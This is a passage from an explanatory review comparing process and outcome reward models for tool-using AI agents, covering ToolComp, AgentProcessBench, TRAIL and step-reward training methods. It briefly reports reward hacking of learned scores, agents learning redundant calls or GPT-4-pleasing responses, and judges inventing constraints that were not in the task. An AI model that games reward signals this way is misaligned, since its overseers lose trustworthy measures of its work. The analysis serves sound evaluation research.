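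In the test, Llama 3.1 8B made 50 attempts at each ToolComp task. The researchers drew 30 of these at random, let each reward model choose one, and repeated the draw 500 times. The best PRM's choice was correct 42.65% of the time and the ORM's 23.89%. They repeated the test with a version of Llama that they had fine-tuned on the corrected trajectories. The PRM's accuracy rose to 60.25% and the ORM's to about 49%. According to Nath and colleagues, 60.25% is close to the share of tasks on which at least one of the 30 attempts was correct, which is the highest accuracy any method of choosing could reach.

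The PRM did better with 10%, 25%, 50% and all of the training data. Its lead was largest on tasks that took 9 to 12 steps, although there were only 62 of those. The published confidence intervals cover the random choice of attempts but not the choice of tasks. With 485 tasks, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain even the 11-point gap, which is more than three standard errors of the difference.

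The table compares all four kinds of PRM that Nath and colleagues trained, using the fine-tuned agent's attempts.

| What each label covers | With observation | Without observation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole step | 60.25% | 55.43% |
| Thought, tool name and input separately | 49.48% | 45.70% |

Including the observation added four or five points, and labelling whole steps added about ten. Of the two PRMs trained on separate labels, one matched the ORM and the other did worse, so training on steps was not enough by itself to beat the ORM.

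The ORM may also have been weaker than it needed to be. An ORM normally learns which trajectories end in a correct answer. This one learned to prefer the corrected version of a trajectory to the original, even if the original had reached the right answer. The Madrid trajectory, which contained a slip but reached the correct answer, would have been a negative example. The corrected version also contained text by GPT-4o, so the ORM could have learned partly to recognise GPT-4o's style, which is useless for choosing among attempts that all come from Llama. The PRMs' pairs had the same weakness, and it isn't clear which kind of reward model was affected more. Since the training tasks had agreed answers, the researchers could have labelled each trajectory right or wrong instead. The experiment therefore compares two ways of learning from GPT-4o's corrections, which is not quite the same as comparing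 process and outcome supervision.

### Combining the step scores

Nath and colleagues tried combining the step scores into one score per trajectory by taking their maximum, minimum, average or product. The maximum gave the 60.25% reported above. The other three gave between 23% and 26%, far below the ORM.

The rules can rank the same attempts differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose a PRM scores the six steps of the Madrid trajectory 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. In another attempt at the same task, the agent runs one web search, misreads the page and gives a wrong answer. The two steps of that attempt score 0.7 and 0.6. The table also includes two rules that Nath and colleagues did not report: the last step's score and the geometric mean, which is the product adjusted for the number of steps.

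| Rule | Madrid trajectory (correct) | Short trajectory (wrong) | Rule picks | Accuracy on ToolComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | Wrong one | 23.68% |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.42 | Wrong one | 23.06% |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.65 | Correct one | 25.74% |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.70 | Correct one | 60.25% |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.60 | Correct one | Not reported |
| Geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.65 | Wrong one | Not reported |

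The minimum and the product both penalise the agent for a mistake it has repaired. The product also favours short trajectories, because every extra factor below 1 makes it smaller. If the agent had asked for the right month the first time, its step scores would have been 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and their product would have been 0.37, still below the wrong answer's 0.42. The geometric mean would correct for length, giving 0.82 against 0.65 for the wrong answer, but it would still penalise a repaired mistake.

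In mathematics, the choice of rule seems to matter much less. Researchers often use the product or the minimum, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for some PRMs and the minimum for others. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the product with the last step's score when choosing among eight solutions, and for three small models the average accuracies differed by a point or less. *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules on problems that combine text and images, and found the geometric mean best or nearly best throughout. One likely reason is that a mistake in a written solution usually goes uncorrected. A PRM that detects it tends to give the later lines low scores too, so the minimum, the product and the last score all fall together, whereas they diverge when an agent repairs its mistake.

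*SCAN* (2025) uses weighted voting. It adds up the minimum scores of all the attempts that reach the same answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. This did better than picking the single attempt with the highest minimum score. For example, if three attempts at the Madrid task ended in "13 degrees" with minimum scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, their total of 1.0 would beat one wrong attempt at 0.6. But voting needs answers that software can match, so it suits ToolComp's numbers and short strings better than a task whose result is a set of changes to a database.

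### Is the winning PRM judging steps or outcomes?

Nath and colleagues looked at many trajectories to see why the maximum did so well. They say that the minimum and the product penalise mistakes that the agent recovers from, as in the example above, and that the average does too. They found that the maximum tends to come from a late step, and late steps are a better guide to whether the trajectory succeeded.

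This explanation weakens the case for scoring steps. When a PRM scores the last step, its input includes the whole trajectory, just as an ORM's does. If the highest score usually comes from the end, the PRM is largely scoring the outcome, and most of its step scores don't affect the ranking.

The poor result for the average supports the same conclusion. In the invented example, one repaired slip barely lowered the average, and the rule still picked the correct trajectory. On ToolComp, the average did almost as badly as the minimum. Giving the earlier steps equal weight cut accuracy by more than half, so their scores were apparently uninformative about the final answer, or even misleading. If every step's score had held some information about whether the answer was correct, combining the scores should have been at least moderately useful.

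The training data may be partly responsible. The history before each step was always corrected in training, so the PRM was never trained on steps that followed an uncorrected mistake, but the test included many of them. Suppose the agent never noticed the wrong month and subtracted 21 from 29. The subtraction is a good step if the numbers before it are right, as they always were in training, so the PRM might well give it a high score. The maximum is especially vulnerable to this error because one high score is enough. A trajectory with scores of 0.97, 0.1 and 0.1 would beat the correct Madrid trajectory.

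Taking the maximum score also makes the ablation harder to interpret. A PRM that scores the thought, tool name and input separately produces three or four scores per step, and the more noisy scores there are, the more likely the highest is a fluke. Nath and colleagues suggest that separate labels did badly because they were noisier, but this effect may also have contributed.

Nath and colleagues do not report two tests that would help show whether scoring steps works better than scoring the final answer. The first is to rank the same trajectories by the last step's score alone. If accuracy stayed near 60%, the PRM's advantage would lie in judging completed trajectories, but if it fell well below that, the scores of earlier steps must have contributed something. The second is to train an ORM on right and wrong final answers.

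Even if the PRM mainly scores outcomes, it still did so better than the ORM. Training on steps might improve the scoring of whole trajectories because step labels show where the errors are, while an ORM has to infer this from a single label for the whole trajectory. This explanation is consistent with AgentPRM, which outperformed an ORM even though only its last score counted in the ranking, and with Lightman and colleagues' comparison on identical mathematical solutions.

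Step and outcome labels can also complement each other. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested reward models on mathematical problems, using the last step's score to choose among 8 to 128 solutions. Adding outcome labels to an existing method based on step labels raised its average accuracy from 72.1% to 73.4%. The paper's own way of combining them reached 74.4%, slightly better than a PRM with far more step labels. Fan and colleagues have also tried combining step and outcome scores for agents.

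A user picking the best of 30 finished trajectories has no reason to care which part of a trajectory the score reflects, but it matters for stopping a bad call before it runs or rewarding individual steps in training. For those uses, the PRM has to recognise the wrong month at step 3, and high accuracy under the maximum rule is hardly any evidence that it can.

### How many outcomes would a learner need?

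The results of experiments like ToolComp depend on the particular models and labels used. Theorists have studied the question more generally by comparing how many trajectories a learner needs when it sees only outcomes and when it sees a reward for every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that outcomes alone are nearly as good by this measure, provided that the data cover the relevant situations.

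In their model, each of H steps earns a reward, and the outcome is the sum. A learner that sees only the sums looks for a rule that assigns a reward to every step in such a way that the totals match the data as closely as possible. A shopper could work out the prices of individual products in the same way from enough receipts that show only the total. The learner then passes the reconstructed rewards to any training method that expects process supervision. For any policy, the error in the policy's estimated average reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a constant times

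H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n),

where n is the number of trajectories, |R| is the number of candidate reward rules, which must include the true one, and C measures coverage. If the task becomes twice as long and nothing else changes, the learner needs eight times as many trajectories for the same guarantee. That is a substantial increase, but it is polynomial. An exponential one would soon make learning impossible.

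Each combination of situation and action has a ratio, which is the chance that the policy reaches it divided by the chance that it appears in the data. C is the largest of these ratios. Suppose a task has 40 steps with two possible actions at each, the data come from random choices, and the best policy always takes the first action. At each step, the best policy takes the first action with probability 1 and the data contain it with probability 1/2, so C is 2. But the best policy's complete trajectory has only about a one in a trillion chance of appearing in the data. Jia and colleagues show that data covering the individual steps are enough for learning from outcomes. The conventional view was that the data had to cover whole trajectories.

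The example works because the situation at step 20 doesn't depend on what the agent did at steps 1 to 19. A tool-using agent's situation normally includes everything it has done and read, so only one history leads to each situation. By the last step, C is then as large as the ratio for whole trajectories, about a trillion with the example's numbers, and the guarantee is worthless. It is useful only if many histories are equivalent in practice. After step 4 of the Madrid task, for instance, perhaps all that matters is that the agent knows the date and Madrid's temperature.

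Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy, which measures how much a step changes that policy's chance of success, can serve as the step reward without changing which policy is best, whereas rewarding Q, the chance of success after the step, can lead to a worse policy. In the Madrid trajectory, with the invented chances of success used earlier, the advantages add up to 0.5, the rise from a 50% chance at the start to certain success. Repeating the web search would add nothing to this total. If the reward were Q, each repetition would add 0.75, so the agent could raise its total by searching again and again.

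*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the near-equivalence between step and outcome rewards to learners that collect their own data, again under a coverage condition. But the paper also describes a class of problems that a learner can solve efficiently with step rewards but that take exponentially many attempts with outcome rewards alone.

Learning from outcomes can take far more trajectories than learning from step scores, even when the increase is only polynomial. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a lower bound using a task with H steps and two actions per step, where the better action adds slightly more (Δ) to the expected outcome. The learner sees only a final result of 0 or H, which varies so widely that it takes roughly 4H²/Δ² trajectories to identify the better action at a given step with reasonable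 confidence. If each step had its own 0-or-1 result, about 4/Δ² would be enough. For a task with 40 steps, learning from outcomes would take about 1,600 times as many trajectories. That difference could be reason enough to score steps when every trajectory involves dozens of calls to paid services.

### When the signal fades

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, is more pessimistic about long tasks. The paper compares a model's reasoning to a production line on which only the finished product goes through inspection. A mistake at step t changes the probabilities of what happens next. But good and bad steps can lead to the same later situations, so the difference between them shrinks as the task goes on. If at most a fraction η of the difference survives each step, at most η^(H−t) of it is left at the end. To tell a good step from a bad one with a total error rate of ε, a learner needs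 at least

n = (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

outcomes, where Δ² is here the size of the difference just after step t. The number grows exponentially with the distance from the end.

With n outcomes, the formula gives a critical horizon of about ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η) steps. A learner can't reliably judge steps further from the end than that. With a million outcomes, Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, the horizon is about 110 steps. It drops to 32 steps if η is 0.7, and to 13 if there are also only a thousand outcomes. Running many attempts from the same point, as GRPO does at the start of each task, helps only up to a limit. If the results of any two attempts have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand attempts are worth no more than ten independent ones.

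Emadi notes that Jia and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply in this setting, because the coverage ratio grows exponentially with the length of the task. The two results are therefore compatible. Most tool-using agents seem closer to Emadi's setting, because their histories rarely repeat.

However, judging a step takes exponentially many outcomes only when the step has very little effect on success. With η = 0.7 and Δ² = 0.1, judging a step 20 steps before the end takes about 10,000 outcomes, but the step changes the chance of success by less than half a percentage point. If the effect is so small because the agent nearly always repairs the mistake, a learner that overlooks the mistake loses little. A small effect is more worrying when the agent fails whatever it does at that step because it can't yet manage the later ones. A good early step then makes no visible difference, although it will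 matter as soon as the agent improves. Step labels can help here, as they could for the small model that nearly always failed in Zhang and colleagues' study.

The learner doesn't necessarily need a label for every step. In Emadi's model, a label partway through a task makes the steps just before it easy to judge. If every step loses information at the same rate, evenly spaced labels work best, though the number needed still grows almost in proportion to the length of the task. For agents, labels would make sense where software can check an intermediate result, such as the date in the Madrid task.

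Emadi recommends moving towards multiplying step scores as the model improves, which is the opposite of what worked on ToolComp. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being correct, the expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that all of them are correct is only 37%. Adding up step scores would therefore reward chains that are mostly correct but still invalid. The product is right for a proof, in which one false line spoils the result. It did worst on ToolComp because an agent with information tools can usually ask again. If step 3 had been a non-refundable booking for the wrong day, the product's low score would have been justified and the maximum's high score dangerous. A good rule for agents would have to consider whether a mistake can be undone, and none of the rules in the table does.

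### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping PRMs

The best-known case against process supervision comes from DeepSeek, the Chinese company that introduced GRPO, which tried PRMs while developing its reasoning model R1 and abandoned them. Its January 2025 report on the model lists three problems. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since labels from models may be unsatisfactory and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek instead trained R1 largely with rewards for correct final answers. Jia and colleagues cite R1 as one sign that the benefits of process supervision may be less fundamental than researchers had thought.

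DeepSeek's experience doesn't contradict the ToolComp result. The company said that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but that their gains in large-scale reinforcement learning were too small to justify the extra computation. Nath and colleagues tested only ranking and left reinforcement learning for later work.

The three problems affect tool-using agents to different degrees. Defining a step is much easier than in mathematics, because each tool call marks a natural boundary. Judging a step is no easier, and perhaps harder, given how often language models disagreed with the human labels in AgentProcessBench. Reward hacking remains a danger whenever an agent trains against a learned score.

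R1 also had an advantage that many agents lack. Its training relied heavily on mathematical and programming problems, where software can check an answer almost at once and another attempt takes only computing time. An agent may have to wait for slow services or pay for each call, and its result may be a report or a travel plan that no program can mark as right or wrong. Outcome supervision needs many attempts, so the case for labelling steps is much stronger under these conditions.

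## How accurately can models judge the steps of an agent?

The case for labelling steps depends on how often the labels are right. Fan and colleagues built AgentProcessBench to measure this. They collected 1,000 trajectories, had people label all 8,509 steps, and compared those labels with those from 20 language models. The best model matched the human label on 81.6% of steps, but it correctly located the first mistake in only 65.8% of trajectories.

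### The trajectories

The benchmark has 200 tasks, 50 from each of four older benchmarks. HotpotQA has questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia pages. GAIA has harder questions that need web research. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests tool calls over several turns, and τ²-Bench simulates customer-service conversations in which the agent must follow a company's policy. Five agents, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempted every task. Attempts averaged fewer than four steps on HotpotQA and about 14 on τ²-Bench.

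The outcome of a trajectory often doesn't match the quality of its individual steps. In successful trajectories, between 4% and 14% of steps were incorrect, depending on the benchmark, while in failed ones, between a quarter and two-thirds were correct. On HotpotQA and GAIA, the first error was often in the first step, because the agent made an invalid call or had no workable search strategy. On τ²-Bench, agents tended to start well and make their first error later, often by breaking a policy or misreading a new request from the customer.

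The share of correct steps can be a misleading measure of an agent. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks, yet a relatively high share of its steps were correct, because it tended to stop early on hard tasks. Suppose two agents fail the same task, each taking three correct steps and then making a mistake. The first stops there with a wrong answer, so 75% of its steps are correct. The second takes six more steps that build on the mistake. The benchmark's error-propagation rule counts all six as incorrect, so only 30% of the second agent's steps are correct.

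### Two measures of accuracy

Each judge receives the whole trajectory, the tool definitions and the same labelling rules. It then labels each step +1, 0 or −1 and the task as a success or failure. Step accuracy is the share of all steps on which the judge's label matches the human label. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the first −1 falls on the same step in both sets of labels, or in which neither set contains a −1.

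The table shows both measures for two invented judges. It uses the Madrid trajectory and the short attempt described earlier, in which the agent ran one web search and misread the page.

| | Madrid trajectory | Short trajectory | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | +1, 0, −1, +1, +1, +1 | +1, −1 | | |
| Judge A | +1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1 | +1, −1 | 7/8 = 87.5% | 2/2 = 100% |
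| Judge B | +1, 0, +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1, −1 | 7/8 = 87.5% | 1/2 = 50% |

Each judge mislabels one step. Judge A gives the redundant search too much credit, which doesn't affect first-error accuracy. Judge B misses the wrong month, so it gets no credit for the trajectory under first-error accuracy. Long trajectories count for more in step accuracy because they have more steps, while first-error accuracy weights all trajectories equally.

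### Results for the 20 judges

The next table gives step accuracy and then first-error accuracy, in per cent, for five of the judges. "Thinking" marks a version that reasons at length before it answers. The last column uses the benchmark's published proportions to estimate the step accuracy of a judge that calls every step correct.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | Kimi K2.5, thinking | GPT-5.2-Chat | Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | Llama 3.3 70B | Every step correct |
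|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 75.8 / 70.4 | 70.6 / 68.4 | 71.4 / 70.0 | 70.0 / 64.8 | 46.3 / 60.0 | 53 |
| GAIA | 79.7 / 65.2 | 66.6 / 58.0 | 69.3 / 58.0 | 53.1 / 46.4 | 36.6 / 30.8 | 38 |
| BFCL | 81.8 / 64.0 | 79.8 / 57.6 | 71.6 / 58.0 | 73.2 / 35.2 | 64.6 / 30.8 | 77 |
| τ²-Bench | 83.4 / 63.6 | 78.3 / 65.6 | 80.4 / 58.4 | 71.8 / 61.6 | 56.9 / 46.8 | 66 |
| Overall | 81.6 / 65.8 | 75.9 / 62.4 | 74.8 / 61.1 | 68.5 / 52.0 | 54.4 / 42.1 | 63 |

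The last column makes the results look weaker. Eight of the 11 open models scored below 63%, so on this measure they were less accurate than a judge that always gives the more common label without reading the trajectory. On BFCL, where about three-quarters of steps are correct, that judge would probably beat all but three of the 20 models. The strongest models clearly beat it overall, but Gemini's 81.6% is only about 19 points higher.

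First-error accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. A judge that never reports a mistake gets credit for every trajectory that contains none, which may be why the smallest Llama model scored higher on first errors (37.5%) than on steps (35.3%). In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of recordings of AI systems doing scientific work, a judge that always named the first step would correctly locate 68.1% of first errors. Fan and colleagues don't report a comparable figure for their benchmark.

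Finding the first error is hard partly because it takes several correct judgements in a row. If the first mistake is at step 4, the judge has to accept the three steps before it and then flag the fourth. If each judgement independently had an 81.6% chance of being right, the judge would succeed only 44% of the time. Real judges do better because their errors aren't independent, and because confusing a neutral step with a correct one doesn't stop them from finding the first error. On the longest quarter of the trajectories, though, step accuracy still fell by 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy by 11 to 22.

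Thinking usually made the models more accurate. It raised Qwen3-8B's step accuracy from 57.1% to 63.2% and its first-error accuracy from 40.7% to 46.0%. But GPT-5.2's chat version scored well above its thinking version on BFCL and τ²-Bench. Fan and colleagues suspect that developers tuned the chat version for dialogue.

Training helped small models judge agents' steps, though less than it helped them judge mathematical solutions. The outcome-only training in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* raised a 4-billion-parameter model's first-error accuracy on AgentProcessBench by about 5 points, from 43.7% to 49.1%. The same model gained about 25 points on mathematical solutions. In mathematics, whether the steps are correct nearly determines whether the answer is right. An agent can fail without any single step being plainly wrong, because it never made a necessary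 call or gathered too little evidence. Training directly on human step labels produced a larger gain on a different measure. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of their labelled trajectories, which raised its step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%.

### Which steps do judges get wrong?

Fan and colleagues broke down the errors of the best closed model and the best open one by label. Both models gave +1 too often, and the open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did so more often than the closed one. Neutral steps were the hardest to judge, and the models most often mistook them for correct ones. Whether an extra search was useful may depend on what the agent does with the result several steps later. Neutral steps make up only about 5% of the benchmark, so a judge could get every one of them wrong and still score about 95%. The weakness matters more in training, where an agent that is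 rewarded for redundant calls may learn to make more of them.

The errors that judges missed included small factual errors in long texts, calls that repeated a failed action unchanged, and subtle misuse of a tool. Judges also marked sound steps as wrong, sometimes by inventing a constraint that wasn't in the task.

A judge that raises many false alarms can appear to detect faults that it has no way of seeing. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Some of the faults left the agent's reply to the customer unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. It can't have detected the faults, because its input was the same as for the clean runs. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the rate at which a judge flags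 the matching clean runs from the rate at which it flags the faulty ones. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. When it saw every step but was asked only about the reply, the difference between the two rates was 0.69 instead of 1. These were artificial faults in a simple setting, but a judge's accuracy evidently depends on its instructions as well as on what it can see.

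AgentProcessBench judges can also use evidence from later in the trajectory, although they are told to judge each step by what the agent knew at the time. A judge that has to stop a bad tool call before it runs doesn't have that evidence. *DeltaTTG* (2026) reuses the benchmark to test progress estimates made from the trajectory so far, counting a step as beneficial if the estimate improves and harmful if it worsens. Direct prompting was right 50.83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result comes from one set-up and uses a different measure from step accuracy, so it doesn't rule out judging in advance, but it does mean that 81.6% is a poor guide to how well a judge would work during a task.

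### Choosing among eight attempts

Fan and colleagues also tested whether step labels help to pick the best of eight attempts at a GAIA task. They compared four rules. The first rule picks the earliest attempt that the judge considers successful. The second picks the attempt with the most steps labelled +1, and the third picks the one with the highest share of such steps. The fourth uses the step labels to choose among the attempts that the judge considers successful. The table gives the percentage of tasks answered correctly.

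| Rule | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 37.7 | 35.9 | 47.2 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Most +1 steps | 41.5 | 45.3 | 37.7 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Highest share of +1 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 45.3 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Outcome, then steps | 43.4 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 64.2 | 58.5 |

Step labels alone did better than the outcome verdict for the two Qwen judges but worse for the other three, however the rule counted the labels. Counting +1 steps favours long attempts, and it was the worst rule for those three judges. Combining the outcome verdict with the step labels did better than the outcome verdict alone for every judge. The best result was 64.2%, well below the 77.4% of tasks on which at least one of the eight attempts was right.

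The differences are not very reliable. All the percentages fit a test of 53 questions, so one question is worth 1.9 points, and the combined rule's gain for Gemini and for the plain DeepSeek model is a single question. A majority vote among the eight answers, with no judge, got 49.1%, and only three of the five judges beat that with the combined rule. The outcome-only rule is also a weak baseline, because it takes the first acceptable attempt. A majority vote among the attempts that the judge accepted would have been a fairer comparison because it would show whether the step labels add anything beyond a sensible way of breaking ties.

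Error propagation made a large difference to the combined rule. When Fan and colleagues had the judges assess each step without carrying earlier mistakes forward, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% with the plain DeepSeek model. That left the three judges within one question of each other. If a ten-step attempt goes wrong at the third step, nine steps may look fine when judged separately, but only two do with propagation, and the attempt drops to the bottom of the ranking. A false alarm at the third step of a sound attempt lowers its rank just as much, so the rule works better with judges that can find real errors and trace their effects.

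### What is the highest meaningful score?

We shouldn't expect any judge to match the human labels perfectly, because human annotators disagree too. The two annotators of each trajectory agreed on 89.1% of steps before they discussed the rest. If they kept the labels they agreed on and settled each disagreement by choosing one of their two labels, an annotator's original labels would match the final ones about 94.5% of the time on average. Someone who took no part in the discussions would presumably match the final labels less often.

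The original annotators had seen labels suggested by three models, so Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 of the trajectories again without the suggestions. The new labels matched the old ones on 84.06% of steps, only two or three points above Gemini's score on the whole benchmark. Above the mid-80s, a higher score may therefore mostly reflect how well a judge has learned these annotators' habits.

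The researchers conclude that the suggestions made labelling easier without introducing much bias. That may be right, but the drop from 89.1% to 84.06% would also occur if the suggestions had biased both original annotators in the same direction. Agreement within the new group would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it. Such bias can't explain Gemini's first place, since the suggestions came from DeepSeek, GPT and Claude models. There is also no human figure for first-error accuracy, so we can't tell how far 65.8% falls short of human performance.

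Some of the disagreement probably arises because the question "Is this a good step?" is so open to interpretation. Judges do much better with narrower questions. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested their system, Sauron, on 2,586 specific requirements for a personal assistant's work, such as consulting a certain bank account before reporting a total. Sauron looks up short passages in the recording of the agent's work and proposes claims about them. A separate check compares each claim with the passage it cites, and a verdict counts only if verified claims support it.

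With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, Sauron's verdict differed from the human verdict on 65 requirements, or 2.5%. In all but three of those cases, the difference was over how to read the requirement, not over the evidence. All the recordings came from one agent doing one kind of work, and Sauron's developers ran the test. Still, the result suggests that precise criteria could remove many of the errors that judges make on open-ended labels. However, someone has to write those criteria for each task, and they may not cover mistakes that nobody anticipated.

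### Locating errors in longer recordings

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is an independent test built from 148 recordings of agents working on GAIA questions and on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. Each recording is divided into spans, such as one model call or one tool call. Experts marked 841 errors and sorted them into more than 20 categories, including misread tool output and repeated calls. Reviewers who checked 63 of the recordings changed the labels on about 5% of the spans. This figure isn't comparable with the 89.1% agreement on AgentProcessBench, because TRAIL's reviewers started from existing labels.

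A judge has to find the faulty spans and name the type of error in each. Recordings from SWE-bench average more than 600,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), which was too long for several of the models tested in 2025. The table compares the best model of that time with a newer one that Sanayei and colleagues tested in October 2026. "Located" is the share of faulty spans that the judge found, and "located and named" is the share of errors for which it also gave the right category.

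| Judge | GAIA: located | GAIA: located and named | SWE-bench: located | SWE-bench: located and named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single pass (2025) | 55% | 18% | 24% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, single pass (2026) | 55% | 22% | 21% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Sauron (2026) | 73% | 44% | 43% | 10% |

The newer model did hardly any better than the old one when it read the recording in a single pass. The two papers may have processed span locations slightly differently, so small differences between their results mean little. Changing the method while keeping the same model improved results much more, at about twice the cost. Sauron with the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra also beat single-pass GPT-5.6 Sol on every measure, at half the cost.

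Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, also found that the method mattered more than the model. Their system has GPT-5.4 assess each span separately and adds an assessment of the whole recording. The share of flagged spans that contained an error rose from 29% in a single pass to 82% on GAIA, and from 7% to 86% on SWE-bench. These figures don't belong in the table above because they ignore the errors that a judge misses. The researchers also work for the company that built the system. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), GPT-4o, judging in a single pass, never picked the exact step that the TRAIL annotators had marked, while always naming the middle step would have been right on 10% of the GAIA recordings. But GPT-4o is an old model, and it was given only each step's name, status and attributes.

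First errors are even harder to find in long research tasks. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 1,000 recordings of agents that search the web and write up an answer, each divided into about 12 spans. GPT-5.4 on its own found the first error in 14.9% of the recordings. The best result was 24.1%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a system that lists the agent's claims, checks the evidence for each and traces which later steps rely on it. On the 400 hardest recordings, no combination of model and method exceeded 12%.

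These scores are far below the 65.8% on AgentProcessBench, partly because every recording in this test contains an error, so a judge gets no credit for correctly reporting that a recording has none. Wang and colleagues also define errors more narrowly. They don't count failed searches or mistakes that the agent recovers from, so the wrong month in the Madrid trajectory would not be an error. Even under this definition, 36.9% of the successful runs in their full collection contained at least one error.

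Results vary across these tests, so it is risky to assume that a judge will be as accurate on a new agent as on a benchmark. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads, so they may not carry over from one agent to another. The paper recommends having people check a random sample of the new agent's trajectories, and reporting a range of possible results where earlier measurements don't cover the new case.

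## How are step scores used to train an agent, and what goes wrong?

Reinforcement learning with one reward per trajectory treats all the steps in a trajectory alike. Suppose an agent fails one of four attempts at the Madrid task because it never notices the wrong month and answers 8. In that attempt, GRPO gives both the call that found the right date and the call for 12 June an advantage of about −1.73, so training makes both less likely.

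With enough attempts, such errors cancel out. The call for the date also occurs in the three successful attempts, where it gets about +0.58 each time, so its four advantages add up to zero. But real attempts differ in wording and in the steps they take, so the errors cancel slowly and training is noisy in the meantime. A group in which every attempt fails is worse, because it yields no signal.

Such groups are common early in training. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026; not the group behind AgentProcessBench) trained a small model on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shop. In the first round of training, all eight attempts failed on 9 of the 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of the 16 WebShop tasks.

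StepTool, an early method that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2024, rewards each intermediate tool call for working and for contributing to the final answer. Rules check the call's format, and GPT-4 then reads the tool's reply, because a failed call may not return an error. For example, if the call omits an author's name, the reply may be a request for the name. GPT-4 also rates the call's contribution from 0 to 5. The last step earns a reward for solving the user's task. Training uses PPO, and a step's advantage includes the rewards of later steps, so a search that leads to a useful call gets part of the credit.

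Yu and colleagues trained one version of ToolLLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, with these step rewards and another with only a reward for the final answer. On the largest part of StableToolBench, a benchmark with simulated web services, the first version completed 61.1% of tasks and the second completed 50.9%. On ToolLens, another benchmark, they completed 47.3% and 39.2%. GPT-4 also judged whether the test tasks were complete, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce responses that GPT-4 rates highly. But the second version was also trained on GPT-4's verdicts, which makes the comparison fairer.

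### Rewarding each tool call

Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with a small trained PRM, the Tool-call Reward Model. They trained it on 10,000 search trajectories with the labels described earlier, where a call gets 1 only if it was both necessary and well made. Human annotators checked 100 trajectories and found that the judgements of necessity and quality were each 89% accurate. A label depends on both judgements, so as many as 22% of the labels could be wrong.

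Ma and colleagues built the classifier from a language model with 3 billion parameters by replacing the output layer, which predicts the next word, with one that estimates the probability that a call should be scored 1. The classifier takes as input the trajectory up to the end of the tool's reply. A 7-billion-parameter version was worse at choosing among finished trajectories, perhaps because 10,000 examples were too few for a model of that size.

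During training, the agent receives the classifier's score for each tool call as a reward at the last token of that call. The reward for a correct final answer comes at the last token of the answer. Each token gets credit only for the rewards that follow it, so the thought before a call gets credit for that call's reward but not for the reward from an earlier call.

GRPO compares attempts with one another, so it also needs the scores on a common scale. Ma and colleagues normalise them turn by turn. They compare the first call of each attempt with the first calls of the other attempts, the second with the second calls, and so on:

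normalised score = (score − mean score at that turn) / (standard deviation at that turn).

If the second calls of three attempts score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The normalised scores are about +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The method normalises the rewards for the final answers separately.

It then multiplies the call scores by a small weight, 0.01 in the GRPO experiments, and adds them to the advantage from the final answer. The best of the three calls gains only about 0.012. If the attempt containing that call failed with an advantage of −1.73, training still discourages the call almost as strongly as it would without the score. With a weight this small, the scores can determine whether a call becomes more or less likely only when all the attempts have the same outcome.

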